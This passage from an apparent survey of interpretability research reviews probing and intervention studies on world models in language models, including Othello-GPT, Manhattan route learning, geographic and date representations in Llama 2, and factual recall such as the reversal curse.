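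To test whether the decoder uses this information, the researchers wrote pairs of texts that described the same beakers. One text ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. In the first text, they replaced the hidden states for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. If those states represent the beakers' contents, the decoder should then treat both beakers as empty, although neither text had emptied both. After the replacement, 75.4 per cent of the instructions that T5 wrote were possible with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the original texts. BART's figure rose to 57.7 per cent, from 20.4 and 16.1.

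So the decoder used the information, at least for beakers. Li, Nye and Andreas did not settle whether the models make mistakes because this internal record contains errors or because they fail to use it.

### A model trained on Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. A player must place each disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

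Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style model, on lists of Othello moves. Each game was a sentence, and each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc was a word. The model received no rules, no picture of the board, and no information about which squares are next to each other. One version learned from about 140,000 tournament games, the other from 20 million games of random legal moves.

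The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the tournament version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

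They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, compared with 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network and about 25 per cent wrong on the untrained one. Control tasks had shown that a flexible probe can learn part of the task itself, so the researchers also tested whether the model uses the board information.

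### Changing one disc

An example from the start of a game shows how their test works. Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays E3, which traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. It is now White's turn, and White has three legal moves:

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | | | | |
| **3** | | legal | black | legal |
| **4** | | black | black | |
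| **5** | | white | black | legal |
| **6** | | | | |

F3 is legal because it would trap the black disc on E4 between F3 and D5. Suppose the researchers want the model to treat E4 as white. They leave the list of moves alone and adjust the hidden state x at the last move:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's penalty when the target is the board with a white disc on E4, and α is the step size. They repeat this until the probe's output matches the new board, and do the same at the following layers, which would otherwise bring back information about the old board.

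If the model uses the board to predict moves, it should stop predicting F3, because that diagonal no longer has a black disc to trap. It should still predict D3 and F5, and it should start predicting C4, E2 and E6, because White could now trap a black disc between each of them and E4. Black's first move always captures a disc, so no real game can reach this board, and the model can't have learned the board's legal moves from a game that passed through it.

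Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests on boards that could occur in a real game and 1,000 on boards that could not. If the new board had five legal moves, they took the model's five most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Predicting F3 instead of E6 would count as two errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones.

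This is much stronger evidence than the probe scores, especially since the intervention also worked on boards unlike anything in the training data.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75.0 per cent with "black", "white" and "empty".

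Linear probes are poor at recovering a disc's color from Othello-GPT because the model encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", and the players alternate. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. On a square with ownership on one axis and turn on the other, these two cases are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the white discs. Subject and verb agreement has the same pattern, which no linear probe can separate. An earlier researcher who probed only for color could easily have concluded that Othello-GPT has no simple code for the board, although it has one based on "mine" and "yours".

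It also simplified the intervention. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states, which lowered the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" made the model treat an occupied square as empty, and lowered the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The Othello result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They reported that the models' internal features could be matched to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples, and that the features were very similar across models.

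### Rules of thumb

A model could also predict legal moves without working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first got every square right with the layer at which the model's predictions of legal moves were first correct. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. This was still true when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

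They suggested that simpler clues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. For example, the model might rely on a square being empty and surrounded by certain discs. But changing a disc in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the model seems to use both the board and these clues.

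*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues as evidence that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented. That analysis found many separate rules of thumb in the model's computations. This finding is compatible with the intervention results, because a model can compute each square's contents with many local rules and then use the result. But local rules may fail in unusual positions, and those failures would barely change an average over ordinary games.

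### Same place, same continuations

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a model can have a high rate of legal moves while ignoring the game. In one hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven would suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

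They proposed a stricter criterion for domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let q(s) be the state that a sequence s leads to, and L(s) the set of all continuations that the model accepts after it. Then

if q(s₁) = q(s₂), L(s₁) must equal L(s₂)

If two routes lead to the same street corner, for instance, the model must accept the same onward routes after either one. It must also tell different states apart, so if a route is possible from one corner but not from another, the model should accept it only from the first.

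The researchers tested this on Manhattan's street network of 4,580 intersections, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. They trained transformers on lists of directions such as "north" and "east", without a map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with varied traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The table gives percentages. The third column shows how often the model treated two routes to the same state alike. The last two columns concern routes to different states. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

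| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state treated alike | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The 100s in the first column are rounded, and the models did make a few errors. The two older tests, which check whether a model's next steps are legal and whether a probe can recover the current state, suggest that all three models had learned the map. None had by the new criterion, although the first two found valid routes between new pairs of places almost every time.

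The failure made the first model unreliable after detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and with 10 per cent replaced, it fell below 10 per cent. But the model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of the turns were detours. It had failed half of the comparisons between routes to the same state, so a model that fails that test doesn't always handle detours badly.

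The test is also strict. Each comparison uses 30 complete continuations, and the model fails if the probability of even one turn falls below 1 per cent after the second route. A model that misjudged one turn in 2,000 at random would fail about half of the comparisons with 50-turn continuations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a test with adversarial sequences partly to avoid such sensitive thresholds.

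Vafa and colleagues partly answered this worry. They reconstructed one street map from the random-walk model's routes, and another from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's error rate. The second map was much closer to the real one. The model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets, so its errors weren't just occasional slips.

When different move sequences led to the same board, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games treated them alike in 98 per cent of cases. It also made nearly all the right distinctions between different boards. The version trained on tournament games scored 0 per cent on the first test, although probes could decode about nine squares in ten from its hidden states. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of its moves with other legal ones, it completed at most 5 per cent of games without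 an illegal move, whereas the version trained on random games still completed at least 97 per cent.

Variety in the training data probably accounts for much of this difference. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games are less varied than random ones. But the tournament version was also trained on less than a hundredth as many games, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

### From orbits to forces

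A model might also reveal what it has learned by how it handles a new task. If a few examples leave many answers open, a learner has to fall back on some pattern, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted their positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

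F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different one in each of five samples, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair. A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the positions contain little information about mass, which the comparison model received directly. However, three of the five formulas also left out distance, which can be worked out from the positions. The transformer had learned to continue orbits without learning anything that helped it much with forces, just as Kepler described orbits accurately without a law of gravity.

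In the same study, Othello models didn't tend to rely on the board when learning new tasks either. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to output the board, they often misplaced discs, but the resulting board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. The models also tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. They had apparently learned to group positions by their legal next moves, which were all that their original training had rewarded them for predicting.

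### What the game models can establish

Othello-GPT shows that a model trained only on sequences can form an internal record of the state behind them and use that record. This refutes the claim that next-word prediction can never produce more than surface correlations. It doesn't show that a general language model keeps a similar record of the situations it reads about, let alone of the world as a whole.

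The successful version of Othello-GPT was trained under unusually good conditions. Its 20 million random games covered a wide range of positions, its vocabulary had only 60 words, and the list of moves determined the board exactly. Ordinary text is selective, like tournament games, and leaves out most of the state of the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a clear case of understanding a changing state, but cautions that the wider world is open-ended, noisy and non-deterministic.

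Othello is also limited as a test because most of the board can be worked out from the set of legal moves, as *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) points out. A probe that finds the board therefore can't show whether the model keeps a general record or only what it needs for its next prediction.

### Which details a model keeps

To separate these possibilities, Li, Cao and Cheung designed a task in which a general record and a useful summary differ. The text describes a row of containers, the objects in them and the desired arrangement. The model must move along the row, picking up and putting down objects. A general record would include the location of every object, but choosing the next action requires only the next object to handle and the direction to move.

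Llama 2 13B reached the desired arrangement in 3 per cent of cases when it had only examples in the prompt, and in 88 per cent after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised decoding scores, corrected for guessing, by roughly 40 to 70 points for the next action, the model's own location and the next containers to visit. It changed the scores for the full contents and names of the containers by less than 5 points.

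The researchers concluded that models favour information about the goal over a general record of the world. But these probes received only the hidden state from which the model predicts its next word. When the researchers instead probed the hidden states of the words for the objects, they recovered the locations with scores above 90. The model may not need to copy every location to the last position, because attention can retrieve a location when it becomes relevant. The result therefore applies only to what the model gathers at that position, and the hidden states across the text may still together represent the complete situation.

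*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* (2026) found a similar shift in a language model acting as an agent in a grid world. Probes recovered the agent's position, the goal's location and planned action sequences. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, its hidden states preserved broader spatial information and longer plans, and this information was reorganised during the reasoning.

### Structures defined in the prompt

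The models in these experiments had mostly trained on the domain in question. A general language model also meets situations that exist only in its prompt, such as the layout of an unfamiliar program. Researchers have studied this with an artificial map. They place unrelated words on a grid, walk randomly from each word to a neighbouring one, and give the model the resulting list. After enough steps, the hidden states of neighbouring words move closer together, so that their arrangement comes to resemble the grid. One measure of this is

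E = Σ aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Both sums run over pairs of words, and aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose the words "city", "wing" and "lamp" are in a line in that order, and each hidden state is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, E is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33. If they are 0, 2 and 1, neighbours are further apart and E is (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 1) = 0.83.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model can use such a map. When the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a new reply. The hidden states for the walk resembled the map equally closely in both cases.

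In a harder task, the prompt also contained pairs of words related by a rule, such as "two steps down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The models reached about 40 per cent at best on a four-by-four grid of words. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so most of the failure wasn't due to an inability to learn the rule.

Lepori and colleagues call the learned maps largely inert, meaning decodable but not used for the new task. But they also found that when the same words appeared again in the example pairs, the words' hidden states resembled the map less closely than during the walk. So part of the problem may be that the map wasn't available where the model had to use it. Leading commercial models that write out long chains of reasoning did somewhat better on the harder task, but they too were unreliable.

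*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* reports a related failure with mazes. The models' written reasoning covered 96 to 99 per cent of the relevant content, but they didn't consistently use it to answer further questions about distances. Their success also depended on the prompt and the format of the maze.

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues improved performance by putting complete worked examples before the question, in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Each example had its own walk, rule pairs and correct answer, but a different arrangement of words, so the model couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 models in the main experiment on all five kinds of map, and they report improvements for nine models from seven families. Examples helped even when their maps had a different shape from the one in the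 question.

The researchers also trained linear probes to turn each word's hidden state into a point, with neighbouring words close together, much as Hewitt and Manning had done with syntax trees. These probes recovered the map about equally well whether the prompt contained no worked examples or 32. But a probe trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them, because the examples had moved the map to nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden states. The probes' accuracy alone would not have shown whether the model used its map well or poorly.

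They then removed the map from the hidden states by repeated null-space projection, the method from amnesic probing. Relative to removing random directions, this did more damage when the prompt contained worked examples, which suggests that the examples lead the model to use the map more. Matsutani and colleagues note that removing random directions controls only for general damage, not for the loss of other information the task needs. The examples may also simply make the task clearer.

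The earlier negative results therefore depended partly on the prompt. Worked examples from other environments also helped on abstract puzzles, web-agent tasks and Othello, so people using a model in an unfamiliar environment may get better results if they first give it a worked example from another environment.

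## Maps and dates in hidden states, 2021 to 2026

The maps in those last experiments existed only in the prompt. A model might also learn a map of the real world from its training text, since writers describe Lyon and Lima in very different terms. Researchers have looked for such a map by training probes to predict a place's coordinates from the model's hidden states for its name. The probes now predict them well, but researchers disagree about what that proves.

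### From BERT to Llama 2

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed BERT-era models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. They put each name into simple sentences, such as "She moved to X", and averaged its hidden states over the last four layers. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. Their score is the share of the control's error that disappears with the real coordinates:

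1 − (error with real coordinates) / (error with shuffled coordinates)

With a linear probe, the larger BERT scored 0.56, Word2Vec (static vectors from Mikolov and colleagues) 0.50, and the smaller BERT 0.45. With a multilayer probe, Word2Vec scored highest at 0.67, and the larger BERT scored 0.59. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, so the probes often found the right continent but little more. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa outperformed the smaller ones, which suggested that size might help.

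It did. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six sets of names and ran each name through Llama 2. They took the hidden state h of the name's last token and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ‖yᵢ − Whᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here y is either a latitude and longitude or a date. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The table gives R² on held-out names for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models. The last two columns are for a further test of the largest model.

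| Names | Number | R², 7B | R², 70B | Proximity error | With a block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
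| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

More flexible probes hardly improved on these scores. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that Llama 2 had learned representations of space and time and possessed "basic ingredients of a world model". They didn't claim that a map is a full world model, and they acknowledged that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

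In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, because in his view a correlation between word use and location is not a map. He pointed out that researchers had been extracting rough geography from text with much simpler methods since at least 2009, and that the probe had placed dozens of American cities in the Atlantic.

### How far a country label goes

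Gurnee and Tegmark had themselves described how a probe could predict places' locations even if the model had no map. If the model's hidden states indicate only which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's average position from its training labels, rather than from the model, and output that position for every place in the country.

The following example has six cities, with longitudes in degrees east:

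| City | True longitude | Country average | Each country reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brest, France | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Strasbourg, France | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Mumbai, India | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| Patna, India | 85 | 79 | 73 |
| Fukuoka, Japan | 130 | 135 | 140 |
| Tokyo, Japan | 140 | 135 | 130 |

The average longitude is 72, and the squared differences between the true longitudes and this average add up to 18,030. The squared errors of the country averages add up to only 194, so R² is 1 − 194/18,030 = 0.99. But the country averages give Brest and Strasbourg the same longitude, so they don't show which city is farther west. The last column puts the two cities of every country in the wrong order and still has an R² of 0.96.

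A high R² can therefore come entirely from sorting places into countries, or dates into centuries, without any ordering within each country or century.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one whole country left out at a time, then applied it to that country. For the other datasets, they left out a state, a borough, a century, a decade or a year. For each held-out name, they measured the proximity error, which is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to the true position than the name's own predicted position is. Random predictions would score 0.5.

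Leaving a country out of the probe's training data raised the error for places worldwide from 0.071 to 0.164, still far below the error expected by chance. The probe tended to place the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference. Probes trained on one kind of place, such as cities, also worked fairly well on others, such as natural landmarks.

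The researchers called the country results weak evidence that the model itself encodes positions, because it might instead encode a hierarchy of labels, such as a region within a continent. If the hidden state for a place in Portugal also marks it as Iberian and European, a probe trained without any places in Portugal could still put it near Spain.

### The same names in static vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of regression on static vectors. An early version used 100 large cities and reached an R² of up to 0.87 for longitude, which is close to Llama 2's score, though the two results came from very different sets of places. The revised version of October 2026 uses Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, with the same split into training and test data. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the word vectors.

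| Vectors | R², coordinates | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Word2Vec | 0.560 | 0.421 |
| fastText | 0.590 | 0.574 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 | 0.785 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.911 | 0.835 |

The static vectors do much worse than Llama 2 on the same names, but they still recover more than half of what it does, even though averaging them discards word order. Word associations alone account for a large part of the score, as with fastText's good results on LAMA.

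The static vectors are also at a disadvantage because the word "Paris" has the same vector whether it refers to the city or to Paris Hilton. Barenholtz therefore tested vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. These matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama 2 7B on year of death, so part of the language models' advantage over averaged word vectors may come from working out which person or place a name refers to. But Wikipedia's editors had already done this for Wikipedia2Vec by linking names to articles, whereas Llama 2 had to do it from the name. Llama 2 7B also still did better than Wikipedia2Vec on coordinates.

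### Order within a country

Barenholtz found that much of the larger models' advantage comes from picking the right country or century. A predictor given only the correct country or century label scores between 0.96 and 1.00 on these datasets, so finer detail can add little.

To measure the finer detail, he subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, and calculated the correlation r between what remained. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no relation. He then removed everything that a linear map could predict from the country or century label, and trained a new probe on the rest. Further tests also removed what static vectors could predict, or an equally large random part. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

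| Removed from the hidden states | R², latitude / longitude | r within countries, latitude / longitude | r within centuries, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Country or century | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.13 |
| The same and the static part | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.03 |
| The same and a random part | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.13 |

A model with a perfect map would show nearly the same fall in R², from 0.88 to almost zero, so the fall doesn't prove that this model has only country labels. In the example with six cities, subtracting the country averages from the true longitudes leaves numbers between −6 and 6. A probe trained on those numbers would get an R² of about 0.01.

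The correlations within countries are more informative. They rose after the country information was removed, because a probe trained on the full hidden states can reduce its error most by getting the countries right, and fitting anything else helps little. The hidden states therefore contain moderate order within countries that the original probe mostly missed. Static vectors account for some of this order, but not most of it.

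This order could still come from finer labels, such as the names of states and provinces. About a quarter of the place names in the worldwide dataset originally ended in one, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A model that only recognises "Iowa" can then put the county in the right part of the United States.

For dates, there is almost no order within centuries, and static vectors seem to share the little there is. This isn't surprising, since the probe on Llama 2 7B had a median error of about 100 years on a random split of the figures.

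Newer models are also less accurate when the question calls for finer detail. In *GPSBench* (2026), models had to name the place at a given pair of coordinates. They got the country right in 59 to 97 per cent of cases, the state or province in 26 to 73 per cent, and the city in 1 to 23 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 96.8 per cent for countries and 23.0 per cent for cities. This decline fits the picture of models that sort places well but are much worse at placing them exactly, although some decline is inevitable because there are far more cities than countries.

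*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on data from Los Angeles had lower errors after researchers fine-tuned the models with explicit locations as input.

### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz also made Gurnee and Tegmark's test harder by leaving out a whole continent at a time. If a model had one direction for latitude and another for longitude, a probe trained on four continents should work on the fifth.

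None of the probes accurately located places on a continent left out of training. When training and test places came from the same continents, the probe on Llama 2 7B had a median error of 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude. With Europe left out, its errors there were 34 degrees of latitude and 24 of longitude, and with the Americas left out, they were 27 and 153. Pooled over all five continents, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than always guessing the average. The probe on GloVe did worse, with −0.52 and −0.89.

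The test is very hard for longitude because, without the Americas, the probe has almost no training examples from far west of Greenwich and must predict values well outside its training range. The original numbering also has a break in the Pacific, where 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are close on the globe but far apart as numbers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made this objection to the Llama 2 map in an email that Marcus published.

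In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict landmarks' positions in three dimensions, which avoids the jump in longitude at the 180th meridian. The average straight-line error was 535 miles, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. But he had first removed about 7,000 landmarks whose country the model couldn't name, which makes it easier for a probe to do well by relying on the country.

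Left-out periods were easier to predict than left-out continents. When Barenholtz left out the people who died between 1600 and 1814, the probe on Llama 2 7B had a median error of 97 years, against 183 for GloVe. Over all five periods, R² was 0.19 for Llama 2 and −0.11 for GloVe. The larger model seems to have a more general ordering of time, though an error of 97 years is almost half the length of the missing period.

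### Is the map already in the text?

Barenholtz's comparison is often read as an argument that the larger models don't really represent geography, but it works equally well as an argument that static vectors represent some. The writer Gwern made this point in a comment on jacob_drori's post, adding that the conclusion people draw can depend on what they already believe about static vectors.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how static vectors could come to contain geography. They assume that how often two place names occur together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

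P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(dᵢⱼ)

Here P(i, j) is the probability that both names occur in the same short stretch of text, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the places, and C is larger for short distances. If two names each occur in one stretch in a thousand, they would occur together by chance in one stretch in a million. The names of nearby towns might occur together five times that often, and those of distant towns half that often.

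Training makes the dot product of two static vectors roughly match the logarithm of this factor, which is 1.6 for the nearby towns and −0.7 for the distant ones, so nearby places get similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for evenly spaced places or dates, the vectors vary in waves along the map or timeline. They also proved that a linear probe can combine these waves to recover the coordinates. They found the predicted patterns for US states and historical years in both static vectors and language models.

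The patterns don't depend on a few telling sentences. When the researchers removed all the statistics on months occurring with other months, the months still formed a circle in static vectors, because words like "ski" occur more often with some months than with others. Barenholtz's early study of cities found a similar link between words and climate, with "dengue" and "coconut" closer to warm cities and "chemist" and "skiing" closer to cold ones.

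This account also weakens the test with missing continents. A combination of waves can match longitude closely across the places used for training and still be very inaccurate elsewhere. A probe's failure on a missing continent is therefore good evidence against a simple pair of directions for latitude and longitude, but not against vectors that reflect real distances.

The comparison with static vectors shows that a high R² is no reason to think Llama 2 has something that word statistics could not supply, but it can't establish that Llama 2 lacks a map. Barenholtz recommends that researchers report static vectors as a baseline and ask whether a model's advantage is finer sorting or a different kind of structure. He also notes that the largest model he tested was Llama 2 7B and that his comparison doesn't cover interventions.

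### Changing the decoded place or date

Interventions test whether the model uses the information, as they did with Othello-GPT's board. The results are clearer for dates than for places.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in Llama 2 13B's hidden states that predicted its numeric answers. The model correctly gave Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As they pushed its hidden states further along one of the directions for birth year, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964 and 1968. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated year was 0.84. For longitude, the correlation was only 0.55.

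The directions weren't specific to one property, though. Across the properties tested, pushes had an average correlation of 0.85 with changes in the intended answer and 0.58 with changes in other answers. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But pushing along the population direction raised the model's figure for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. The directions may partly encode "a larger number" rather than a date or a population.

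Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that tracked time or place. Setting one time neuron to different values changed the decade that Llama 2 7B predicted for a song, a film and a book. They tested two space neurons only by switching them off. One mattered most for climate classifications, and the other for the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These two neurons could be detecting climates and regions rather than coordinates.

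Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the hidden states of city names in GPT-Neo, a GPT-style model with 1.3 billion parameters, and had it name each city's country. When they moved the position decoded from those states closer to the true one, accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points. When they moved it away, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The large fall is weak evidence, because pushing the hidden states away for 80 steps without a target may have damaged other information.

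One study tested a more informative, targeted change. It moved Tokyo's decoded position towards Buenos Aires and passed the result to a classifier trained to read the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and Japan's fell, but not by enough to change the prediction. Even a changed prediction would only have shown that the altered information helps to sort cities by country.

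Davis proposed a test that requires more than sorting. If the probe puts an American city in the Atlantic, researchers can ask the model how far that city is from another. An answer that matches the wrong position would suggest that the model uses the decoded map. Davis thought such an answer very unlikely. A correct answer would be harder to interpret, because the misplaced city might be the probe's error and not the model's. Researchers could avoid this problem by intervening on the model to move a city's decoded position within its own country, then checking whether the distances the model gives to several other cities all change to match.

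## What larger models recall, and whether they hold facts they do not state, 2020 to 2026

LAMA only allowed single-token answers. Newer models write whole sentences, so researchers can ask them ordinary questions. Larger models recall more facts, but whether they recall a fact still depends on how often the training text stated it and in what word order. Researchers have also trained probes that pick out correct answers the model doesn't give. Some take this as evidence that models hold facts they do not state, but a probe and a model's answer can differ for other reasons.

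### Questions without documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested T5, which had learned to restore missing stretches of text. They fine-tuned it on pairs of questions and answers, then asked it new questions without giving it any documents to consult. They called this closed-book question answering, after the kind of exam. The questions came from web searches (Natural Questions and WebQuestions) and from quiz leagues (TriviaQA). These are the percentages of answers that matched an expected answer:

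| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B with extra training | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Giving T5 fifty times as many parameters added 21 points on TriviaQA but only 7 on Natural Questions. The extra training, in which the model filled in names and dates that the researchers had removed from Wikipedia sentences, added another 10 points on TriviaQA without making the model larger. On Natural Questions, T5 scored not far below the best system that searched for documents, which reached 41.5 per cent.

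The scores are probably too low. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 supposedly wrong answers to Natural Questions by hand, only 62 per cent were really wrong. Some gave the expected answer in different words, and some were correct but missing from the list of accepted answers, such as a particular launch site where the expected answer was "Florida". Some questions had no fixed answer because they gave no date. Correcting for these problems raised the estimated accuracy to 57.8 per cent.

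Fine-tuning may also have inflated the scores, because the training questions can teach a model which answers are common, as trained prompts did with BERT. A wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART had trouble retaining details and answering questions about those it had retained.

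### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured how recall depends on the training text. For each question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and this held for models with up to 176 billion parameters. The paper also reports evidence that the relationship is causal.

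Larger models were better at rare facts, but "Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few training documents cover. Giving a model relevant documents along with the question reduced the problem.

Rare facts were still hard for fairly small models in 2025. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. The models' most direct answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time on average.

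### The reversal curse

A database that stores the triple (Daphne Barrington, directed, *A Journey Through Time*) can look it up from either end. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a language model may be able to recall it from only one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one, each in 30 different wordings. Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. The table shows how often the model then gave the right answer, in per cent:

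| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the model was trained on facts with the name first and then prompted with the description, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and including other facts in both orders in the training data didn't help. Yet models easily reversed a statement given in the prompt, so they could make the inference but hadn't learned the reversed fact from training on the original statement.

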